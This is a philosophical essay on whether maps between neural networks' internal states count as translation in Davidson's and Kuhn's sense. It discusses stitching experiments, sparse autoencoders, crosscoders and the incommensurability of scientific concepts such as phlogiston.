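One clear advantage of stitching over fieldwork is that the researcher knows exactly which photograph each network received, while the interpreter has to guess whether Lena is looking at the snow or the sky. With matched inputs, direct matching pairs two states because the same thing in the world produced both. Vec2vec lacks this advantage because it learns its map from the vectors alone, without matching them to things in the world.

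The other half of the condition, charity, is where stitching is most misleading. Grant describes a version in which training adjusts the map $T$ until the receiver behaves as the sender does. With $h$ for the sender's state, $f_1$ for the rest of the sender and $f_2$ for the rest of the receiver, the training minimises the average over inputs of

$$\ell\bigl(f_1(x, h)\;\|\;f_2(x, T(h))\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the two outputs. Training treats every disagreement as a fault in the map, and never as a difference of opinion. Davidson's interpreter, by contrast, let Lena be wrong about the sprinkler.

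Training the map on correct labels is even more charitable. Suppose the sender misclassifies five of every hundred trucks as cars. A faithful translation would preserve those errors, but task loss matching rewards a map for correcting them, much as an interpreter might silently correct a witness's testimony and then vouch for the witness's accuracy. We therefore can't tell from the stitch's score how often the sender and receiver originally agreed.

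Davidson thought that nobody can interpret without assuming a great deal of agreement, so building agreement into the test isn't by itself an objection. But the assumption must be open to correction. In the German case, the interpreter has to use the same clause for "Schnee" in every sentence, and Lena can always say no. A stitching layer is constrained in a similar way only if it has too little freedom to fit any mapping the researcher trains it to produce. An affine map from ten tight clusters to ten answers can fit almost any pairing of them, which is why it could learn to call every 7 an 8.

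Charity is limited in some experiments, since some stitches with untrained or differently trained senders failed. Direct matching on many varied inputs also limits it, because the map has to reproduce the receiver's own states. A map trained this way comes close to satisfying Davidson's fifth condition, but one trained by task loss matching on a few classes does not.

### Two English speakers and two classifiers

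A more general difficulty is that if two language models both write English, their sentences can be translated into one another without stitching. A researcher can pair each English sentence with itself and correct for the occasional word the models use differently, like "yawl" in Davidson's example. The success or failure of a stitch would not change whether the sentences can be translated.

Suppose someone stitches two image classifiers. The classifiers have no sentences apart from the labels that researchers gave them, so there is nothing to translate. The map therefore seems to be either unnecessary or not a translation.

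The first half of this dilemma assumes that a language model writes English about the world we live in. Two philosophers of media and technology have recently disagreed about this. M. Beatrice Fazi argued in 2024 that a large language model, which learns by predicting text, has no access to the outside world but builds an internal one made up of vectors and the relations between them.

Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* uses Davidson to argue against this. When a model invents a court case, we can call this a mistake only if we take most of what it writes to be about the things we talk about, so we have to treat its output as language about our world. Denson concedes that we interpret the model without supposing that it believes anything or holds any sentence true. He suggests that the beliefs of the people who wrote its training text connect its output as a whole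 to the world, though not each sentence individually.

In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi replies that people and models share tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, but not an ontology. She argues that a court case invented by a model is an error only for the human reader, because for the model an output is true as long as it coheres with the model's own encoding. She thinks there are three worlds, one human, one machine and a third that humans and machines build together. She also rejects Davidson's assumption that interpreting something means translating it.

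Denson has the stronger argument about what models write. If coherence with its own encoding were enough to make a model's output true, "Paris is in Spain" could be true for the model and false for us without any disagreement about Paris. We would have no reason to think the model's sentence was about Paris. Davidson makes the same point in his remark about whales.

But Denson's argument shows only that we must assume a common world to interpret the text. The assumption may still be false of what goes on inside the model, so Fazi's caution seems justified here. She could treat a map between two models as a comparison of two inner worlds, and vec2vec's accuracy would then be evidence that the inner worlds of text embedding models are alike in structure.

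Denson holds that there is neither translation nor failure of translation between a model's vectors and natural language, because we have no reason to think that the model's underlying machinery uses a language. He compares it to a brain, whose electrical activity makes speech possible but isn't speech. If he is right, a map between two models' vectors isn't a translation between languages, and its failure wouldn't be a failure of translation.

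The dilemma leaves out a third case, in which one model writes only Finnish, the other writes only Basque, and nobody knows both languages. A map between their internal states could help produce the first Finnish–Basque dictionary, much as maps between word embeddings have matched the vocabularies of human languages. But to check the dictionary, we would have to see whether Finnish speakers accept a sentence in the same circumstances in which Basque speakers accept its translation. If they didn't, we would reject the dictionary however well the vectors lined up. The map would help us find a translation, and Davidson's conditions would apply to the sentences it led us to.

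### Content below the level of language

A defender could argue that a state can have content without sentences. A mouse's brain contains a map-like representation of its surroundings, which can be accurate or inaccurate although the mouse has no words for places. Chalmers counts such states as generalized propositional attitudes, and even allows that a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a goal. If a network's states have contents of this kind, a map between networks could preserve them without any language.

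Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and then decoded the positions of the pieces from its internal states. When they changed the activity that represented a black piece on one square to the activity for a white piece there, the network's moves became more appropriate to the altered board.

Suppose a researcher maps the first network's states into a second network that also plays Othello. If the second network then plays as though it had been given the first network's board, even for boards she didn't use to fit the map, the map has preserved which boards each state fits, and not just a geometrical pattern. It has also done so square by square, which is a modest kind of compositionality.

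This reply seems right about the Othello players, and it makes Davidson's demand for sentences look too strict as a condition for sharing any content at all. Davidson would have rejected the reply, because he argued in a 1975 essay that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have thoughts, a view that anyone who thinks dogs have beliefs already disagrees with.

But this reply limits what a map can prove, because Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes is about languages. If maps preserve content of some simpler kind, a successful map shows that two networks represent some of the same facts, but not whether they have the same scheme in his sense.

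The defender might also object that Davidson's evidence was too limited. As Chalmers points out, Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence. In a 1974 reply to Davidson, the philosopher David Lewis let the interpreter start from all the physical facts about a man called Karl. Researchers studying a network are in a similar position, since they know its weights, internal states, inputs and outputs. Chalmers calls the task of getting from these facts to a system's attitudes computational interpretation.

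To say what a network's states represent, we need a theory of what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Chalmers finds two kinds of principle in most such theories. According to information principles, a state represents what it correlates with, usually its cause. According to use principles, what a state represents depends on what it makes the system do.

The two ways of fitting a stitching layer correspond roughly to these principles. Direct matching pairs states produced by the same input, and task loss matching pairs states that lead to the desired answer. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither principle gives a complete theory, because the information principle works badly for abstract concepts and the use principle leaves many contents undetermined. If this view is right, neither fitting method should be enough to show that two states mean the same thing.

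Combining the methods would help, but not always. For example, when every 0 is on a red background, the colour network's state for red and the digit network's state for 0 have the same causes and lead to the same answer.

### Indeterminate beliefs

Suppose we had a theory that assigned beliefs and goals to networks. Chalmers hopes for what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might contain "Goal: I win", followed by "If I move the queen to f8, I will win" with a probability of 0.8.

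*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a poster by Marcus Ashby listed in the programme of the philosophy and psychology conference ESPP (2026), objects that there may be no single correct log of a system's attitudes. The argument concerns interpretivism, the view that a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation of it assigns. If several incompatible sets of attitudes explain everything the system does and satisfy every constraint on interpretation, then the log depends on the interpreter's choices and not on facts about the system.

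A rival to the chess log might explain the same move by giving the program the goal of losing and the belief that moving the queen to f8 will probably lose. Charity rules out this rival if the move is a good one, because the rival credits the program with a false belief. Ashby claims in the abstract that other rivals can satisfy even the demand for ideal rationality, but gives no example there. The findings of Sutter and colleagues give the claim some support, since a researcher who allows unrestricted alignment maps can fit many different algorithms to the same network.

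If two logs of a network's attitudes fit it equally well, and a map matches its states perfectly with those of a second network, then both logs fit the second network equally well too. A perfect match therefore shows that whatever is true of one network's attitudes is true of the other's, but not what those attitudes are. Davidson could accept this if the two logs differed only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius, but not if the program wants to win according to one log and wants to lose according to the other.

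Ashby concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or find stricter constraints and justify them. Chalmers can give it up, because he can appeal to information and use without supposing that the best interpretation creates the facts. Giving it up is harder for a defender of translation maps, because Davidson's account of translation is itself interpretivist. The defender could keep that account by adopting stricter constraints, but researchers now constrain their maps only with limits such as linearity, and nobody has shown that a shared belief must satisfy them.

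## What is lost when a map between networks is imperfect?

Even the successful maps in the earlier experiments lost something. We need to know how large a loss is and which part of the representation it affects before we can ask what it implies about the two networks.

### Measuring a loss

Suppose one network's state holds two numbers, the temperature and the rainfall at a weather station, and another network's state holds only the temperature. The two numbers are independent and have equal variance. A map from the first network to the second can be perfect. The best map in the other direction copies the temperature and always fills in the average rainfall.

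Reconstruction error measures how far the mapped states are from the receiver's own. Researchers often report it as the fraction of unexplained variance,

$$\mathrm{FUV} = \frac{\sum_k \lVert T(x_k) - y_k\rVert^2}{\sum_k \lVert y_k - \bar y\rVert^2},$$

where $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the two networks' states for input $k$, and $\bar y$ is the receiver's average state. It is 0 for a perfect map and 1 for a map that always returns the average. In the weather example it is 0 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, so a researcher who tested only one direction could miss the loss entirely.

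The drop in task performance depends on what the receiver uses its state for. The hybrid works as well as the receiver alone if the receiver's late layers issue frost warnings, but does no better than guessing if they issue flood warnings.

We can also check which features survive the map, which here keeps the temperature but loses the rainfall. An average over the whole state can hide such a loss when the feature is rare. Suppose the states have a total variance of 100, and a feature that appears in one input in a thousand moves the state by 3 units. The feature accounts for about 0.009% of the variance, so a map could drop it with almost no effect on the reconstruction error.

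### Small and large language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues made all of these measurements on language models in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. They took a small and a large model from each of three families and fitted one affine map from the small model's residual stream to the large one's, and another back. They trained the maps by direct matching on ordinary web text, with an extra penalty if a vector didn't return to its starting point after a round trip.

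The table gives the cross-entropy of the next-token predictions. Lower is better.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Small to large and back | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

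Chen and colleagues describe the hybrids' predictions as close to the original models', which is accurate for GPT-2 but overstates the match for the other two families. When the small Gemma feeds the large one, the cross-entropy rises by 0.92, so the hybrid typically gives the correct next token about 40% of the probability that the large model does. Every hybrid did worse than either of its two models, although GPT-2 small into medium came within 0.01 of the small model's cross-entropy.

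Mapping from the small model to the large one and back raised loss by less than 1% in every family, but this is weak evidence that the upward map is good. For Gemma, the same upward map raised the large model's loss by 39%. It evidently puts the small model's state into a form that the downward map can convert back but the large model's late layers can't use well. The training penalty rewards this reversibility, just as vec2vec's cycle-consistency loss rewards any swap that a second swap reverses.

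In the opposite round trip, the downward map squeezes GPT-2 medium's states from 1,024 numbers into 768, and the upward map expands them again. The loss afterwards is only 2.81, compared with 2.77 for the untouched model. Applying the upward map to the small model's own states gives a loss of 3.08. So the narrower space can't be the main reason that loss is higher. The small model's states seem to lack something that the large model uses, or at least not to hold it in a form that an affine map can extract.

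### Splitting a state into features

To find out which features a map loses, we first have to divide a state into features. Single neurons are poor candidates because a network can store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. In two dimensions, for example, three features can point in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second is active, with strength 4, the state is about (−2, 3.5). Its dot products with the three directions are about −2, 4 and −2. Replacing the negative results with zero gives the correct strength for each feature. This works only if few features are active at a time. If the first two are active with strength 1, the same procedure gives 0.5 for each.

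A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from examples. It computes a strength for each of thousands of features and then rebuilds the state from their directions:

$$f(x) = \sigma(xW_e + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b_d.$$

Training rewards an autoencoder for accurate reconstruction but allows only a few features to be active for any one input. A researcher labels each feature by looking at the text that activates it. In the smaller Pythia model, one feature responds to words ending in "-bility" and another to nouns that follow "the". The features depend partly on the method, since Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

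Chen and colleagues moved whole autoencoders from the small models to the large ones by mapping the large model's state into the small model's space, applying the small model's autoencoder, and mapping the result back. Because both maps are affine, these three steps are equivalent to a single new autoencoder for the large model. It performed much worse than the original, with unexplained variance rising from 17% to 52% for Pythia, from 11% to 39% for GPT-2, and from 21% to 42% for Gemma.

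They attribute this partly to the narrower space, since the transferred features can't reach every direction in the larger one. For GPT-2, this seems to be a small part of the explanation. Mapping the medium model's states into the narrower space and back raised its loss by 0.04, but when the transferred autoencoder rebuilt the states along the way, the loss rose by 0.96. Most of the damage probably comes from giving the autoencoder states unlike those it was trained on.

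The transferred autoencoders were still a useful starting point for further training. On Pythia, training that started from them reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, even after counting the computation used to fit the maps.

### Which features transfer

Probes transferred better than autoencoders. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on the small Pythia model's full states for eight yes-or-no classification tasks. When the map translated the large model's states, the probe did about as well on them as one trained directly on the large model. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features also transferred on most tasks, but did poorly on computer code and on identifying languages until the researchers retrained them.

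Chen and colleagues tested the map on steering vectors, which are directions that a researcher adds to a running model's states to change its output. For each of twenty European languages, they took the average difference between Gemma's states on that language and on English. They then steered each model with its own vector and with the vector mapped from the other model, and counted how many answers to 163 English prompts were in the target language.

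| Language | Small model, own vector | Small model, large model's vector | Large model, own vector | Large model, small model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |

The direction that makes a model answer in German transferred almost perfectly, but the one for Greek did not. The map failed to connect the two models' Greek directions, although each makes its own model answer in Greek more than 80% of the time. Transfer was better for languages that were more common in the web text used to fit the maps, as we would expect, since rare features contribute little to the fitting error.

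A borrowed vector can work better than a model's own. The large model answered in French 9% of the time with its own vector and 69% with the borrowed one. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese followed the same pattern, so the large model's own vectors for these languages were probably poor or the steering strength was wrong. Chen and colleagues' summary score divides the borrowed vector's success by that of the model's own vector and caps the result at 1, so it counts these cases as perfect transfers.

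Steering a model to follow formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because the vectors depend on the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The text used to fit the maps contained no such markers. Some instructions also had only about ten examples.

They then compared structural and semantic autoencoder features. To tell them apart, they had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but changing the subject matter, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". Features that were active in all versions counted as structural, and the rest as semantic. For every feature, they correlated its estimated effect on the next token before and after transfer. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features mostly transferred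 either well or badly.

They suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific subject matter, which would be a real difference between the models. They also note that structural features are active more often, so a map that minimises average error gains more by preserving them. In that case, the difference would come from how the map was fitted. Comparing structural and semantic features that are equally common would help to decide between these explanations.

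### Features that only one model seems to have

A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a single dictionary of features for two models at once. For each input it computes one set of strengths $f_j(x)$ from both models' states, then rebuilds each state using that model's own directions:

$$\hat h^{A}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{A} + b^{A}, \qquad \hat h^{B}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{B} + b^{B}.$$

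A feature that matters to both models has a long direction in each. If $d_j^{A}$ is close to zero and $d_j^{B}$ is long, the feature seems to belong to model B alone. Lindsey and colleagues compared a base language model with its chat version and found such features, which looked like concepts that chat training had introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found that most of the apparently chat-only features were artefacts of the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. The original penalty, known as L1, is

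$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\bigl(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\bigr).$$

One of the two ways it can go wrong is complete shrinkage, in which a feature that is weak in the base model loses its base direction. Suppose a feature has size 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, its strength is 1, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.2. Keeping the base direction would remove a squared error of 0.01 but add 0.02 to the penalty, so training sets it to zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it too.

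In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared feature into a chat-only feature and a base-only one. If both directions have length 1, the penalty is $1 + 1$ for either the shared feature or the split pair, so it does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

To detect such cases, they measured how much of the base model's state a supposedly chat-only feature could explain when freely rescaled. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs and doesn't penalise the length of a direction. A split pair then takes up two of the kept places instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test, whereas most of those from the L1 version failed.

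They also used a kind of stitch to check whether the features affected behaviour, adding chat-only features to the base model's state and running the result through the chat model's late layers. With BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens measured, compared with 6% for the other half. With L1, ranking the features by the lengths of their directions didn't pick out the ones that mattered.

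The features that survived include one for false statements by the user, one for questions about the model's own feelings, and several for different kinds of refusal. Minder and colleagues can't tell whether chat training created these features or only made existing ones active in new situations. The crosscoder's list is incomplete. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's state that the crosscoder didn't reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it did.

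Later studies, including *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), use BatchTopK because of these artefacts. But the choice of penalty doesn't always settle which features are exclusive to one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a standard model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. It counted 3,226 features exclusive to the standard model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. However, the features didn't separate clearly into these two groups and a shared one, so the counts depend heavily on the cutoffs the researchers chose.

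In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different companies using a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for each model. An ordinary crosscoder favours shared features because they help to rebuild both models' states instead of one. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In a simulation where the exclusive features were known, their method recovered more of them than the ordinary crosscoder, but usually also mislabelled more shared features as exclusive. On the real models, most features it labelled exclusive didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the political ones appeared only in some training runs.

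To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear stitching map between the two models, used it to translate the feature's direction, and steered the second model with the result. They scored the feature as exclusive if the second model's behaviour didn't resemble the first's. This test could have wrongly labelled Greek as exclusive to the small Gemma model. Greek steering worked in both Gemma models, but the small model's Greek vector did almost nothing in the large one after mapping. Features about Taiwan or Hong Kong are probably rare in ordinary text too, so the map might also miss them. Jiralerspong and Bricken call their score a proxy, and claim only that the other model has no matching linear direction, not that it lacks the concept.

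### Matching spectra, poor retrieval

A loss can also appear large because the researcher chose an unsuitable map. *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (Sarkar, 2026) compares DINOv2, an image model, with MiniLM, a text model, on 1,000 captioned photographs. For each model, it builds a graph by linking every item to its fifteen nearest neighbours, then computes the graph's eigenvectors. These are patterns of variation that range from broad divisions between regions to fine differences between neighbours. The eigenvalues, or spectrum, measure how quickly each pattern varies across the graph.

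The two spectra were close, with a typical difference of 0.043 after scaling the largest eigenvalue to 1. Sarkar then fitted a functional map, a small matrix that translates one model's patterns into the other's. With 500 matched pairs, the map found the right caption for 4.3% of the images. He concludes that the two models capture a similar amount of structure but organise it differently, and he attributes this to the representations rather than the method.

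The evidence for this is thin. Two models can have similar spectra even if no useful map exists between them. Sarkar gives no figure for two unrelated models, so we can't tell whether 0.043 is unusually small, and he acknowledges that his way of building the graphs may have made the spectra more alike. A Procrustes rotation fitted on the same 500 pairs found the right caption for 55.5% of the images, so the functional map missed a correspondence that a simpler method could find. One reason is that the functional map keeps only 50 to 100 patterns out of hundreds of dimensions.

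But the rotation's score is probably inflated. Sarkar describes only one set of 1,000 pairs, so he seems to have included the fitting pairs in the test. With 20, 100 and 500 fitting pairs, which are 2%, 10% and 50% of the test set, the rotation scored 2.1%, 12.1% and 55.5%. If it matched every fitted pair correctly in the last case, it matched only about 11% of the others, though that is still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. He also cut DINOv2's 768 numbers down to 384 to match MiniLM's, which may have lowered the rotation's accuracy. We therefore can't tell from this study how much of the loss is due to the two models.

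### A bound on stitching error

The theorem in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* is an upper bound. Let $R_2$ be the receiver's average squared error on its task, and $R_{\text{stitch}}$ the hybrid's error with the best linear stitching layer. Let $\tilde A$ be the average squared distance between the receiver's states and the best linear prediction of them from the sender's. Finally, let $\kappa$ be the largest factor by which the receiver's late layers can magnify a difference between two states. The bound is equivalent to

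$$\sqrt{R_{\text{stitch}}} \;\le\; \sqrt{R_2} + \kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}.$$

The hybrid differs from the receiver only in the state at the cut, and the late layers can magnify that difference by at most a factor of $\kappa$. For example, if $R_2 = 0.04$, $\tilde A = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 2$, the hybrid's error is at most $(0.2 + 0.2)^2 = 0.16$. If $\kappa = 50$, the limit is about 27, which is too large to be useful.

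A small reconstruction error therefore guarantees a good stitch when the late layers don't magnify the error much, but a stitch can also be good when the error is large, as in the frost warnings example. The theorem covers squared error, so it doesn't apply directly to the cross-entropy results for language models.

The paper also proves a lower bound on the hybrid's loss for some pairs of networks. If the sender's late layers could have learned whatever the stitching layer and the receiver's late layers compute together, the hybrid can't have a lower loss than the best network with the sender's architecture, however well the linear map is fitted.

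### Ordinary causes of loss

Before concluding that two networks represent the world differently, a researcher should check four ordinary explanations. The first three concern the map and the data, and the last concerns what the sending network has learned.

1. *Too few examples.* An affine map from GPT-2 small to medium has 787,456 adjustable values. If refitting it on half the examples clearly raises the error on new inputs, more examples would probably lower it.
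2. *A map that is too weak.* If a more flexible map does better on new inputs, the affine map was missing something. The flexible map may be computing the answer itself, though, so it needs a control that starts from the raw inputs.
3. *Inputs outside the fitting data.* The researcher can measure the error separately for each kind of input, then refit with more of the kinds that did badly. Greek, the chat markers and vec2vec's results on medical records all call for this check.
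4. *Information that the sender never stored.* The sign of this is a pair of inputs that the receiver distinguishes but to which the sender gives the same state. In the weather example, a dry day and a wet day at the same temperature are such a pair, and no map can separate them.

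## Would a failed or lossy map show that two networks are partly incommensurable?

If a map between two networks works well except on one group of inputs, and the researcher has ruled out ordinary causes such as too few examples, she may want to say that the networks have different concepts in that area. That would be partial incommensurability, in which one cluster of terms or concepts can't be translated but the rest can. Davidson argued that nobody could establish even this limited claim about two speakers. Kuhn thought that historians of science run into such cases all the time.

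### A different concept or a different opinion?

Davidson accepted that we can recognise a local failure of translation, but denied that we can tell whether it comes from a difference in concepts or in beliefs.

Suppose six paint samples run in equal steps from green to blue. Lena's interpreter calls samples 1 and 2 green, 3 and 4 turquoise, and 5 and 6 blue. Lena calls the first three "grün" and the last three "blau". So when someone points at sample 3, Lena accepts "Das ist grün" and the interpreter rejects "That is green". The interpreter could translate "grün" as "green" and conclude that Lena has a false belief about sample 3, or she could decide that "grün" covers a slightly wider range of shades than "green" and that Lena is right. She can always make up for a change in what she takes Lena to mean by changing what she takes Lena to believe.

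Most of us would choose the wider range, just as we would decide that the man with good eyesight uses "yawl" for a ketch. Davidson agrees that one reading can be more plausible, but he argues that "no general principle, or appeal to evidence, can force us to decide" whether a difference lies in beliefs or in concepts. If foreign speakers reject a sentence that we translate as one our whole community is attached to, such as "Nobody can be in two places at once", we will be tempted to say that they have a different scheme. Under another translation, the same behaviour looks like an ordinary disagreement.

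A change of vocabulary doesn't settle the question either. Davidson imagines a Minister of Scientific Language who wants people to talk about physiological states instead of feelings and intentions. Someone who obeys might use the new phrases exactly as he used the old words, and so keep the same concepts.

Some cases can still be clear, just as a fire engine is clearly red even though no sharp line separates red from orange. The yawl case seems nearly as clear, because we know that the man can see the boat. Davidson could reply that we know this only because we share so much else with the man. That seems right, and it counts against the idea of concepts "radically different" from ours. But a failure confined to one cluster is not radical in that sense, so Davidson's argument is weaker against it.

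### Phlogiston

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. If the side of a square is 1, its diagonal is $\sqrt{2}$, and no unit of length goes into both a whole number of times. But we can still compare them. The diagonal is longer, and its length is 99/70 of the side to within one part in ten thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn repeatedly said that incommensurable theories can be compared too.

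Kuhn had not always made clear how limited the failure was supposed to be. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, traces the idea from a broad contrast between the methods, observations and concepts of rival scientific traditions to a failure of translation between a few terms. McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn's thesis was always local and that the later version doesn't weaken it. Either way, the later version is the one that bears on Davidson's argument. Kuhn (1983) replied to Davidson and the philosopher Hilary Putnam in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that most terms mean the same in both theories, and that translation breaks down "only for a small subgroup of (usually interdefined) terms" and the sentences that contain them.

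One of his examples is the chemistry of phlogiston. Many eighteenth-century chemists held that everything that burns contains phlogiston, which escapes during burning. They thought that roasting a metal also drove off its phlogiston and left a powder called calx. They called air without phlogiston "dephlogisticated air", in which things burn very well.

"Calx" is easy to translate as "metal oxide", but each substitute for "phlogiston" works in some of the old sentences and fails in others. "Oxygen" won't do, because phlogiston leaves the metal and oxygen joins it. "Lack of oxygen" does better. "Roasting a metal removes its phlogiston" becomes "Roasting a metal removes its lack of oxygen", which is awkward but true. However, "Wood contains phlogiston" becomes "Wood lacks oxygen", which is false, since oxygen makes up over 40% of the weight of dry wood. "Readiness to combine with oxygen" fixes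 that sentence, but a readiness isn't a substance, so it can't escape up a chimney as phlogiston was supposed to.

Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, explains that Kuhn traced the difficulty partly to the words "principle" and "element". Chemists no longer use "principle" as a chemical term, and "element" now has other uses. In the old theory each word expressed several things at once, so we can't replace the words one at a time.

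A historian could instead translate each occurrence according to what it refers to. When a phlogiston chemist collects dephlogisticated air, the gas is oxygen, so the historian can write "oxygen". When the chemist talks about phlogiston itself, the word refers to nothing. But this translation would not show readers why he thought the two terms belonged together. For this reason, Kuhn criticised accounts on which a translation need only preserve reference.

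### Learning a language without translating it

Kuhn's main reply is that a historian can understand the old terms without being able to translate them. He calls this interpretation. An interpreter faced with a text that makes no sense learns a new language, much as a child does, but learning it doesn't guarantee that she can translate it into her own. Kuhn thinks this kind of interpretation is possible and essential, and that historians can do it without translation, which he considers neither possible nor essential.

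Kuhn's later paper *Dubbing and Redubbing* begins with a historian who meets passages in an outdated scientific text that make no sense. Kuhn had this trouble himself as a graduate student reading Aristotle's physics. The passages became clear once he saw that the Greek word translated as "motion" also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change, so a stone's fall and a plant's growth were two cases of the same thing.

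Kindi reports that Kuhn first saw his own work on Aristotle as resembling that of Quine's translator, but later decided that Quine's translator was really learning a language rather than translating. A learner becomes bilingual but may still find no adequate way to put a particular word into her other language. Kuhn therefore thought there might be no adequate translation, whereas Quine expected many equally good ones.

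The reply works against the charge that untranslatable ideas must be unintelligible, but it doesn't yet answer Davidson's question about concepts and beliefs. Phlogiston chemists held that burning releases something, and the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier held that it absorbs something, which looks like a difference in belief. Both sides could also consider the same evidence, that calx weighs more than the metal it came from. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* credits the philosopher Philip Kitcher with seeing that phlogiston chemists did not simply ignore this evidence, and that only a few of them tried to explain it by giving phlogiston a negative weight.

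Still, we can correct an ordinary mistake about sample 3 or the weight of a powder on its own, whereas giving up phlogiston meant revising "element", "principle", "calx" and "metal" together. This suggests, as a rough test, that the more terms we have to change at once to remove a disagreement, the more reason we have to call it a difference in concepts. Davidson could fairly object that this makes the difference a matter of degree, but we can measure the degree, and more easily in networks than in chemists.

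### Sankey's defence and its limits

Putnam said it was "totally incoherent" to call Galileo's ideas incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, answers that a theory's special vocabulary is only part of a language. Medieval physicists explained the flight of a thrown stone by an "impetus" inside it. That word can't be defined in Newton's mechanics, but we can explain it in English and show why Newton's terms don't capture it. This isn't contradictory, because English contains both vocabularies. Similarly, a researcher can describe how each of two networks sorts the inputs even if neither network's categories can express the other's.

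Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, argues that translation is a relation between two languages, while understanding is a relation between a speaker and a language. A language is translatable into another if the second has the means to say the same things. Children can't learn their first language by translating it, since they have nothing to translate it into, and bilingual people don't translate every sentence in their heads. So someone may understand a sentence that her other language can't express.

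Sankey also objects to Davidson's position. Davidson ties the notion of truth to translation into a language we know, but he allows that a few sentences may resist translation. Presumably either such a sentence or its denial is true. If we may call it true only after adding the missing words to English, then whether it has a truth value depends on whether it belongs to our language, and Sankey rejects that conclusion.

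His defence has limits, some of which he points out himself. It covers only exact translation, so a good paraphrase of "phlogiston" doesn't refute it. It also covers only specialised vocabularies, not whole languages, because we can always add words to a natural language. The philosopher Jerrold Katz held that anything expressible in one language is expressible in every other. Sankey accepts a version of this, assuming that languages can keep growing, but calls the concession trivial. Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, reports that linguists have found counterexamples to Katz's principle as he stated it, although the evidence is often hard to interpret and weaker versions may survive. A theory is harder to extend than a language because its laws rule some things out. Lavoisier's chemistry can't simply add a word for the substance that escapes from burning bodies, because according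 to that theory no such substance exists.

The most serious gap is that Sankey doesn't directly answer the argument about partial failure. He mentions it in a footnote, then replies to a different argument, that charity requires translation. He also thinks the principle of charity is wrong for scientific theories, since most past theories were false. He suggests that historians should assume scientists' beliefs were rational given their evidence, but not that they were true. The advice is sensible, but it makes Davidson's problem worse. If an interpreter needn't count most of a theory's claims as true, she has even more freedom to decide whether an odd sentence shows a strange concept or a false belief.

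### What a researcher knows about a network

Davidson argues that a complete failure of translation makes no sense. Sankey replies that people recognise codes before breaking them, and that travellers recognise the local language without understanding a word. This reply is stronger for networks. An image classifier that correctly labels thousands of photographs it wasn't trained on must represent something about them, and anyone can check this without a map to another network. A failed map is therefore no reason to doubt that the network represents something.

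A researcher can also test directly which inputs a network distinguishes. If two inputs produce identical states at a given layer, the later layers can't treat them differently, whatever beliefs or concepts we attribute to the network.

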